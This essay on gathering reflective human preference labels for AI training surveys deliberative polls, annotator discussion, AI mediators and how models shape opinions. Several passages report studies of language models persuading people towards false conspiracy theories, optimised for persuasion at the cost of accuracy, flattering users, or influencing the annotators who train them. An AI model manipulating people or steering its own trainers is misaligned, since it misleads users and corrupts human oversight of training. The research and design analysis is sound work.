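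In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a joint forum on AI agents with several companies. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to high-risk uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

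The conditions attached to these opinions are useful to a developer, because "ask before you pay" gives much more guidance on how to train a financial agent than "people distrust financial agents" does. But the two accounts don't give before-and-after figures, so they don't show how much deliberation changed people's opinions.

They also do not name a product that a company changed in response. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the results underscored the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. This falls short of giving participants authority in Coyne's sense, as South Korea's government did in 2017 when it let a deliberative poll guide its decision on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. Stanford has announced another forum on agents for 2026, with more companies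 and a wider scope.

### Objections to group deliberation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme. They mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to fit in with the group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll weakens both causes, since the briefing is balanced, the groups are mixed and nobody has to announce a final opinion. Their results in Dallas support this. But discussion in general has no consistent effect on polarization. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 80 papers, about half of which reported more polarization and half less.

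Sunstein's argument applies more directly to many labelling projects than to deliberative polls. If a company asks its usual annotators to deliberate together, they may be similar in age, education and politics. The group would then lack the random sampling that is meant to protect deliberative polls from the problem Sunstein describes.

Confident speakers may also sway the rest. In 2022, Robert Luskin and colleagues found no general tendency across 21 deliberative polls for groups to move towards the opinions of their socially advantaged members. This is reassuring about influence based on class, education and sex, but a persuasive speaker can come from any background. Goyal and colleagues averaged over statements, not speakers, so a person who spoke ten times counted ten times. Short turns and a queue limit how long anyone can speak at once. A developer could measure the remaining influence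 by randomly choosing who speaks first in each room and checking whether the room's labels drift towards that person's initial choice.

Even when people are invited at random, they choose whether to accept, and a weekend of political discussion doesn't appeal to everyone. A similar control group makes the measured change more credible, but doesn't make the participants typical of the public. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that in the five-country forum, the deliberators and controls were balanced on demographic traits and attitudes to AI, but it claims representativeness only for gender. Paying for people's time, travel and childcare should help more people accept. The developer can also compare the first answers of people who accept with answers to a short survey of people who decline.

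The organisers' control is harder to deal with. Outside groups, including the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum. Vetting can remove a slanted argument, but the vetters see only the proposals they are given. If a company asks how an agent should request approval, participants may never discuss whether the agent should handle money at all. The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* describes a technical paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines the commissioning and remit of projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

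Results from a single poll can't show whether the briefing was fair. In Dallas, opinions on all five polarized immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants, despite the organisers' efforts at balance. Perhaps the arguments on that side were stronger, or perhaps the briefing or the experts made them look stronger. As with fact sheets, giving different rooms briefings by independent teams would help show whether the briefing was fair. Letting participants add their own proposals would reduce the company's control over the agenda.

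### From a few dozen proposals to thousands of labels

The participants in Dallas judged 47 proposals in a long weekend, but a reward model may need tens of thousands of comparisons. If ten people discussed each pair of answers for ten minutes, 10,000 pairs would take nearly 17,000 hours of their time. A developer could instead have 200 people spend half an hour on each of 20 general rules, which takes 2,000 hours. Three annotators could then apply the rules to every pair, spending two minutes each per pair, which adds 1,000 hours.

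Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, tried a small version of this with seven annotators, who labelled 11,973 online comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. In three training sessions of 90 minutes, the annotators discussed examples and helped to revise the definitions. They then labelled on their own and met weekly to talk about difficult cases. The researchers compared the annotators' agreement with that of earlier crowdworkers who had labelled comments from a template. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

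| Quality | Earlier crowdworkers | Annotators who discussed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

These large gains can't all be attributed to the discussion. The researchers also interviewed candidates before hiring them, paid them by the hour and told them each week how their labels compared. They selected comments that were more likely to show the qualities in question, which can change alpha by itself. In pilot studies with crowdworkers, rewriting the definitions raised agreement on almost every quality without any discussion among the workers.

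The annotators may also have agreed more because they learned a shared reading that others would reject. None of those who gave their political views placed themselves at or to the right of the centre. This matters a good deal if annotators are supposed to represent the public, but little if their job is to apply the designers' judgment to more cases.

One group can discuss the rules and another can apply them. A random sample of people could decide how a chatbot should handle assisted dying, and paid annotators could then apply the decision, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest for their values cards. The main risk is that a short rule may not capture what the group meant. For example, "Set out both sides and don't state a view" doesn't cover a user who asks which side has the stronger arguments.

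To check whether the rule conveys what the group decided, the developer can have some of the deliberators label the same 100 pairs as annotators who have only read the rule, then compare the labels. Suppose the deliberators agree with one another on 85 percent of pairs. If the annotators agree with them on 83 percent, the rule conveys most of what the group decided. If the figure is 65 percent, the rule needs more detail or examples.

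### Discussing only the disputed pairs

A developer can also have annotators label alone first and discuss only the pairs they disagree on. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues studied such discussions among crowdworkers, using one task with objective answers and one that was more subjective. They found that discussion can make answers more accurate. Whether a group resolved its disagreement depended on how divided it was at first, why its members disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case.

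Knowing why annotators disagree is useful. If one of them missed a sentence, a minute of discussion will probably settle the matter. But when two annotators want different things from a chatbot, more discussion may only wear one of them down. The developer should therefore let annotators record that they still disagree and should collect the final labels privately.

A serious weakness of this approach is that it misses mistakes all the annotators share. In the blood-pressure example, three annotators who lack the key fact may all prefer answer A, and because they agree, they never discuss it. Adding a random sample of unanimous pairs to the discussions would show how often this happens.

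Selecting disputed pairs also makes discussion look more effective than it is. Suppose each of three annotators has a 60 percent chance of choosing A every time they see a pair. They will disagree 72 percent of the time. If they answer the disputed pairs again without discussion, they will be unanimous on 28 percent of them by chance. A discussion that resolves 28 percent of disputes may therefore have achieved nothing. To measure the effect of discussion, the developer needs a control group of disputed pairs that annotators answer again without discussing them.

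Discussing rules works well alongside discussing disputed pairs, because rules give annotators a common question to answer and disputed pairs reveal cases the rules didn't anticipate. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' annotators were still finding new difficulties weeks into the work, so a developer should expect to revise the rules at least once and relabel the affected pairs.

### Statements written by an AI mediator

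Members of a group can also work towards a shared rule without talking to one another. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a system called the Habermas Machine.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members then write criticisms of the statement, and the system uses them to revise it.

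The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the successful statements included dissenting opinions while reflecting the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. They have released their code and data, so other developers can test the method on their own questions.

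A preference of 56 percent is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The result also shows only which statement people liked better. Everyone can like a vague statement because each member reads it differently, but such a statement would be a poor rule for annotators. "Chatbots should be honest but respectful about assisted dying" might win wide support without settling any comparisons between responses. The developer can test a statement by asking each member to apply it privately to a few pairs. If members approve of the statement but label the pairs differently, they haven't agreed on a rule.

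The mediator may also steer the group through its choice of which opinions to combine and how to word them, and members may adopt a fluent summary that is presented as their view. Running the same written opinions through the mediator several times would show how much the result depends on the draft. If most members agree after reading one draft that a chatbot may state its view, but most disagree after reading another, the group doesn't yet have a position that a developer can train on.

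### A trial for the assisted-dying example

Before paying for a full poll, a developer could run a trial with 600 people from a random sample. Everyone first labels 30 pairs of answers about contested laws. The developer then randomly assigns 200 people to a control group that gets no briefing or discussion, 200 to read a balanced briefing, and 200 to read the same briefing, discuss it in groups of ten, and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, everyone labels the same 30 pairs again, along with some new ones.

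The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of the briefing, and the difference between the last two measures the added effect of the discussion and the experts. If the briefing produces nearly all the change, the developer can skip the discussion and spend the money on more annotators. If the discussion also makes people apply their views more consistently to the new pairs, it may be worth its cost.

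The developer has to account for the rooms when analysing the results, because a shared discussion can make answers correlated, just as a shared critique can. If the correlation within a room is 0.1, ten people carry about as much information as five independent ones, and the 200 deliberators count as roughly 105. For the same number of participants, many small rooms therefore give a more precise result than a few large ones. The dataset should record which room each label came from. Without this, a buyer can't tell whether a majority view was common across the 200 people's discussions or came from a few persuasive conversations.

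## Telling better judgment from persuasion

Suppose an annotator in the blood-pressure example prefers answer A, reads a critique of it, and switches to B. They may have learned that people with high blood pressure can feel well. Or they may have grown tired of defending A, or just agreed with whatever they read last. In each case the preference label changes to B, which is more accurate here. But an annotator who switched out of tiredness or deference would probably have switched after a false critique too.

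A re-ask control shows how many labels a process changes beyond chance, but not whether the changes are improvements. To judge that, a developer needs a standard, and there are several to choose from:

| Standard | What the developer does | Encouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tries the process on questions with known answers | More labels are right |
| Mirrored treatment | Shows different people equally polished cases for opposite answers | One case moves people much more than the other |
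| Persistence | Asks again weeks or months later | People keep their new answers |
| Endorsement | Asks people whether they trust the way they decided | Most do, even after learning how the process worked |
| Convergence | Compares people who began on opposite sides | They end up closer together |
| Agreement with a legitimate procedure | Compares the changes with those in, say, a deliberative poll | Answers move in the same direction |

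A persuasive process can pass most of these tests without improving anyone's judgment.

### When the answer is known

Accuracy is the best standard where it applies. If a developer only wants evidence about a fact, it hardly matters whether annotators understood the pharmacist's note or took it on trust, as long as their labels are right. But annotators who believe whatever they read will do well on any test in which everything they read is true, and they may then give wrong labels when the developer uses the same process on new questions where the note or critique is wrong.

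Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested persuasion in both directions. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

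| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far towards falsehood as towards the truth. The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds but left the effect of arguing against it about the same. When the model argued for a theory, 26.5 percent of its claims were plainly false in the first experiment and 5.9 percent in the third.

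In the first experiment, arguing for the truth produced large shifts in belief more often than arguing against it, an advantage that the averages don't show. Sixteen percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of people who heard arguments for it.

These results support planting false critiques among the true ones to check whether annotators rely too much on the critic. They also suggest that developers should verify a critic's individual claims, because annotators can't be relied on to reject the false ones. For questions of value, the final label can't be checked against an answer key.

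### The mirrored-critique test

A developer can still learn something by showing different people opposite critiques. Randomly chosen annotators read a critique of A, others read an equally long and polished critique of B, and a re-ask control reads neither. Here are two invented results, as the share of each group that prefers A at the end:

| | Control | After a critique of A | After a critique of B |
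|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| Second result | 60% | 40% | 62% |

If $p_0$, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares in the three columns, two numbers describe each result:

$$\text{pull} = p_B - p_A \qquad \text{asymmetry} = (p_0 - p_A) - (p_B - p_0)$$

The pull is how much the outcome depends on which critique the developer shows. The asymmetry is how much more the critique of A shifts people's judgments than the critique of B does.

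In the first result, the pull is 30 points and the asymmetry is zero, which means the labels follow the critic. The developer could produce a majority for either answer by choosing what to show, so neither 45 nor 75 percent is a good estimate of what people think on reflection.

In the second result, the pull is 22 points and the asymmetry is 18. The critique of A probably contained something that the critique of B lacked. That would make sense in the blood-pressure example, where the critique of A adds a medical fact and the critique of B points out a coldness that annotators had already noticed.

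The asymmetry may instead arise because the critique of A is better written, so the developer should have several writers or models each produce a pair of critiques and check that the asymmetry appears across the pairs. Both critiques must also be truthful. Costello and colleagues' first two experiments were close to a mirrored test on questions with known answers, and the results were nearly symmetrical when the model could lie, so symmetry doesn't prove that the two answers are equally good.

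The test needs many people because the control group's share counts twice in the asymmetry. If each person answers once and each group has 200 people, the margin of error is about 17 points, so an asymmetry of 18 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 600 people in each group, the margin is about 10 points. For a fixed total number of people, the control group should be about twice as large as each of the others.

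The study would benefit from another group that reads both critiques, with half the group reading them in each order. If the order makes a large difference, many people are following the last thing they read. If it makes little difference, this group's answers are a better guide to considered opinion than those of people who read only one critique.

Suppose the second result came from the assisted-dying example, where A is the answer that states a view. On balance, 20 percent of annotators shift after reading a critique warning that one chatbot could sway millions of people, and 2 percent shift after reading one that calls the reserved answer evasive. Annotators may have judged the first argument more important, or they may have found it more vivid, or been new to it but already familiar with the complaint about evasiveness. No expert can say how much weight the risk of mass influence deserves,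 whereas a pharmacist could confirm the missing medical fact.

A symmetrical result, in which two groups hear good arguments for opposite sides and each moves towards the side it heard, would be just as hard to interpret. Someone who hears one good argument and no reply to it may be reasonable to move towards that side, so the groups could move in opposite directions without anyone having been manipulated.

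### The danger of fluent briefings

Research on AI persuasion is a reason for developers to be careful with briefings that read well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models. The models tried to change people's minds using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or giving facts and evidence.

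Telling models to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 percent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 percent with the other strategies.

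The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods may instead be a by-product of making so many claims. This is still a problem for developers, because their annotators would be reading the false claims.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. When open-source models used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies, they became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims in their replies fell by 2.2 points. A developer who drafts several briefings and keeps the one that changes the most labels does much the same thing on a small scale.

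People can be persuaded without conversing with a model. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, and the published comparisons imply that it moved them by about seven points. A developer might write information sheets of the same length.

In 2026, some of the same researchers compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive after coaching. They matched the AI systems only when the systems were held to the debaters' own message length and pace, about 50 words per message and a minute and a half between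 messages.

The slower AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the limit changed the length, speed and content of messages together. But participants were clearly poor at judging what they read, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

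A developer can keep briefings short enough to check every sentence, and give opposing critiques a similar length and a similar number of claims. Asking annotators whether they learned something would be a poor substitute for checking, because feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Lasting changes and satisfied annotators

Persuasion can last, so a lasting change of view may not reflect learning. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 study followed people for five to ten months. Among those who answered again, the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuasion fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

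Most of the persuasion wore off, but so did most of the opinion change after the deliberative poll in Dallas, where participants had heard both sides and questioned experts. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones. They can also hold a false belief for years if nobody corrects it. Asking again after a few days is still useful for finding people who gave in from fatigue or to please the developer, since both pressures should weaken after the session.

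Endorsement fares worse when people don't know that someone has misled them. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the model that argued for a conspiracy theory more highly than the one that argued against it:

| Rating | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information, from 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
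| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (+2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Participants rated the two models as about equally unbiased. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model that supported the theory may have been more pleasant to talk to because it agreed with them. An annotator could likewise rate a flattering critique higher than an accurate one.

Asking people whether they endorse their new opinions would be more informative if they first learned how the process worked. Participants who had heard arguments for a theory were then told that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, so they didn't stand by their new opinions once they knew where these had come from.

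But belief might also have shifted back after an honest conversation if someone had called that conversation into question. The researchers measured the effect of a debriefing only on people who had heard arguments for the theory, so there is no comparison. In a mirrored test, a developer can debrief both groups the same way, by telling them that a model wrote the critique they read to argue one side and then showing them the other critique. If many more people in one group take back their new answer, the critique that group read first was probably the weaker one.

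### Agreement from opposite sides

One-sided persuasion can lead people who began on opposite sides to the same answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they found the better one. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after an AI system argued for it. Persuasion like this can shrink the gap between opponents and supporters even if nobody hears an argument against the policy.

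Confusion and fatigue can also make annotators converge. Suppose a long, repetitive briefing leaves annotators so tired that they pick answers at random. About half of those who initially preferred A will choose A, and so will about half of those who initially preferred B. The two groups will then choose A at the same rate, but their choices won't reflect any judgment about the answers. A re-ask control wouldn't rule this out, because its members wouldn't be as tired, so the developer should also check whether annotators still catch planted errors.

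Convergence is stronger evidence of better judgment when people reach the same answer by different routes. If annotators who read a pharmacist's sheet, searched the web, or questioned a doctor all moved towards B, one writer's style is unlikely to be the reason. The three sources could still share a mistake, though. On questions of value, people who understand each other better may find that they disagree more than they had thought.

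### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

If no result proves that people judged better, a developer could check whether a process changes opinions the way a fair procedure does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the fair procedure for comparison. People who disagree about taxes or climate policy might still agree that balanced information and discussion are a legitimate way to change someone's mind.

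The benchmark takes 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

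The researchers encouraged participants to explore their own views with the chatbot as a discussion partner, and they didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 percent of participants said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after AI conversations with the average change in the original poll:

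| | American policy questions | Questions about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the polls' changes, after discussing the topic | Positive ($p$ = 0.02) | Positive ($p$ = 0.01) |
| Link with the polls' changes, after discussing travel | Not significant ($p$ = 0.46) | Not significant ($p$ = 0.26) |
| Change in the spread of opinions after discussing the topic | +0.11 | +0.10 |

In the original polls, the spread of the ratings, measured by their standard deviation, fell by 0.13. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also fell, by 0.31 points, but it hardly changed after AI conversations (+0.03, $p$ = 0.71).

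The conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The control group makes it less likely that answering twice or using a chatbot caused this. But that group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with 255 in the other group, so a similar link would have been harder to detect there.

Matching the direction of a poll also doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Two people could both come to support nuclear power, one after questioning competing experts and the other because a chatbot kept repeating one side's talking points. Hewitt and colleagues raise this objection themselves and advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. Such training could reward a model for steering people to the polls' conclusions by any means that worked.

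The differences in spread and partisanship suggest that the processes may not be the same. Hewitt and colleagues propose that the models may have been sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, while poll participants met people who disagreed with them. Their data don't test this explanation. The evidence that AI conversations spread opinions out is also uncertain, because the difference from the control group fell just short of significance ($p$ = 0.07).

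The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated them differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most qualities. This is another reason not to use annotators' satisfaction to measure how a process affects their judgment.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Someone has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing, and no choice is free of bias. Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracies, and all the data are American. Old polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues on which the relevant facts had changed. An AI system might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by providing a fact that the briefing missed, but this would lower its score on the benchmark.

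For preference labels, the benchmark is most useful for flagging possible problems with a critic. If a critic repeatedly moves annotators in the opposite direction from a well-run poll on the same question, the developer should read the critiques to find out why. Agreement with the poll is weaker evidence about whether the critic improves judgment.

### Moving labels through training and wording

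Developers write the instructions and the question, so they influence annotators even when they show them no arguments. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* measures this influence in a driving game where the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value. Participants learned the scoring rules, then chose between pairs of short drives. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

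The same scoring rules can support opposite choices. Suppose a car starts six moves from the goal. In one drive, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first drive has the higher score so far, but the car can then finish with at most 40 points, compared with 44 after the second drive. Someone who judges by the points already earned will choose the first drive, while someone who judges by the quality of the decisions will choose the second.

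The researchers tried to move participants towards one way of judging or the other:

| Intervention | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number for each drive | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
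| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed the number without telling participants to use it. In the last experiment, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The groups were small. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question written to favour one way of judging significantly moved people towards another instead.

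Labels that fit the intended way of judging didn't guarantee a better result. People who had learned to calculate the points earned gave labels that matched that measure more consistently, but reward models trained on those labels produced good driving less reliably than one might expect. Most of the other interventions led to better driving.

The paper describes these interventions as changing how people express their preferences without changing what they value. That is plausible in a game whose scoring rules the researchers taught, but less so where people construct their preferences on the spot. In the blood-pressure example, "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer would be safer to follow?" could produce different majorities, and both majorities could be sincere.

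Whether this kind of influence is legitimate depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can reasonably train them to apply it. If they are giving evidence about medical safety, asking about safety is better than asking vaguely about preference, and a pharmacist can check whether the change improves the labels. But if annotators have authority over how a chatbot should handle assisted dying, teaching them to "prefer the answer that best respects neutrality" would decide the issue for them. In every case, the developer should publish the training materials and the exact question with the dataset.

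### Which judgments count?

The problem becomes harder when an AI system can change the people whose judgments train it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of this. Let $\theta$ stand for everything about a person that affects their judgments, such as their beliefs and emotions, and let $R_\theta(a)$ be the score that someone in that state gives to an action $a$. If the person's state goes from $\theta_0$ at the start to $\theta_H$ at the end, a developer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

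$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this now, so he would score the first exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at +100. By the third step, converting him gives the higher real-time total. Converting him gives the higher final total from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of everything that led to his conversion.

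Counting only Bob's initial judgment would protect him here. But if he already believed the theories when the developer asked him, the system would have an incentive to keep him believing them, even if he later began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wish would push him into lasting unhappiness.

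Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which judgments count, and find that each can either reward undesirable influence or prevent too much of the desirable kind. These four are the most relevant to preference labels:

| Judgments that count | Equivalent in labelling | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | Immediate labels | Preserves mistakes that the person would later correct |
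| The person's at the end | Labels after a critique or briefing | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Labels from a control group that later reconsiders on its own | Gives up improvements that the system could help people make |
| Those of a state the developer considers correct | Labels from, say, fully informed annotators | Someone has to decide which state is correct |

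Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for language models to the second row. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get good labels by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Reflection could expose these tricks, but it also lets whoever writes the critiques influence the annotators. The risk grows if a company also trains the critic on the resulting labels, because training then rewards the critic for getting annotators to agree with it.

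The formal structure doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose Bob dreads music lessons but would be glad of them once he could play. Most people would judge this differently from his conversion to conspiracy theories, although the scores could be identical. By the same reasoning, a table of labels before and after a critique can't show whether annotators learned something or were misled.

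One cautious rule is to accept only influence that is *unambiguously desirable*. A system passes if the person, in every state they could reach, would expect its actions to be at least as good as if it had done nothing. A rough equivalent for annotators would be to keep a majority label only if most people choose the same answer in the control group and after each of two opposing critiques. A pair on which 80, 70 and 88 percent prefer A in those three conditions would pass. Both invented results from the mirrored test would fail, because the majority for A disappears when people read the critique of A.

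This rule protects the reward model from a persuasive critic, but it also discards many of the labels that make reflective judgments worth collecting. In the blood-pressure example, it would discard the later majority for the sound answer, even though medical evidence supports that answer. The assisted-dying example has no such evidence, so the developer should decide which process's judgments will count before seeing which answer that process favours.

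## Using language models to predict reflective judgments

Once a developer has decided which process's judgments will count, such as those made after a briefing or a group discussion, it may be able to afford to run that process for a few hundred pairs of answers, but not for fifty thousand. A language model could cover the rest if it could predict what annotators would choose after the process.

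This idea covers three different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual prediction | An annotator's first answer and the material they will read | The same annotator's later answer | Real later answers from the same people |
| Group prediction | A description of the people and the process | The share who would choose each answer afterwards | Results from a real group |
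| Substitution | The prompt and both outputs | Its own verdict, after reasoning at length | Depends on what the annotators are for |

In the blood-pressure example, suppose an annotator prefers A because they think patients need encouragement. A model doing individual prediction might correctly predict that this person will still choose A after reading the pharmacist's sheet, but a model standing in for the annotator should choose B.

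### Fast and slow answers from the same people

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) seem to have been the first to set out individual prediction clearly, in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people across two tasks. Each judgment was a probability that a statement was true. In the estimation task, people judged statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" without looking anything up. They gave a fast answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and then had another three minutes to settle on a slow answer. In the fact-checking task, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web, with stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

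An algorithm then had to predict the slow answers, and its score was the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\left[h(q,u)-\hat{h}(q,u)\right]^2$$

where $h(q,u)$ is the slow answer that person $u$ gave to question $q$, $\hat{h}(q,u)$ is the prediction, and $T$ is the set of test cases. If someone's slow answer is 90 percent and the algorithm predicts 60 percent, that case adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the sum.

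| Prediction | Estimation | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best baseline algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best baseline algorithm, with most slow answers removed from its training data | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The typical human answer to true statements or to false ones | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm cut the error by 29 percent on estimation but only 10 percent on fact-checking. It pooled everyone's answers to each question and did not use the question's wording or the identity of the person answering.

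Predicting the correct answer with full confidence did worse than always predicting 50 percent, because many people were still unsure or wrong after several minutes. A model can therefore get better at answering questions without getting better at predicting people's answers.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test, mainly because the fast and slow answers were too similar. Slow answers were more accurate, but by less than they had hoped, and people could finish early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds. The typical person answered only about five questions, which made it hard to separate differences in skill from luck. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The researchers tried a third task, in which scientists judged how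 useful a paper was for their own work. These judgments would have been closer to preference labels, but too few people volunteered.

Today's language models largely remove the problem with wording. They can handle a question they have never seen, often answer it correctly, and guess reasonably well how hard people will find it. The last row of the table suggests how much this might help, since knowing which claims were true would have beaten the best algorithm on fact-checking. But a better model can't fix the other faults, because they are in the data. If people hardly change their answers, the data contain little information about what changes their minds.

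The published results also don't compare the algorithms with a rule that simply repeats each person's fast answer, which is the most important comparison. In at least some of the tests, the researchers hid that fast answer from the algorithm four times out of five. The scores therefore don't show whether any algorithm could predict who would change their mind.

### Predicting one person's change of mind

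In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this with current models. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants gave their view on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and gave their view again. Six language models then simulated each participant from a profile of their demographics and personality.

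When the profile included the person's real first answer, the six models' predictions of the second answer were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, and only one model was biased in a consistent direction. Without the first answer, all six models failed. A developer who wants to predict reflective judgments therefore still has to collect immediate ones.

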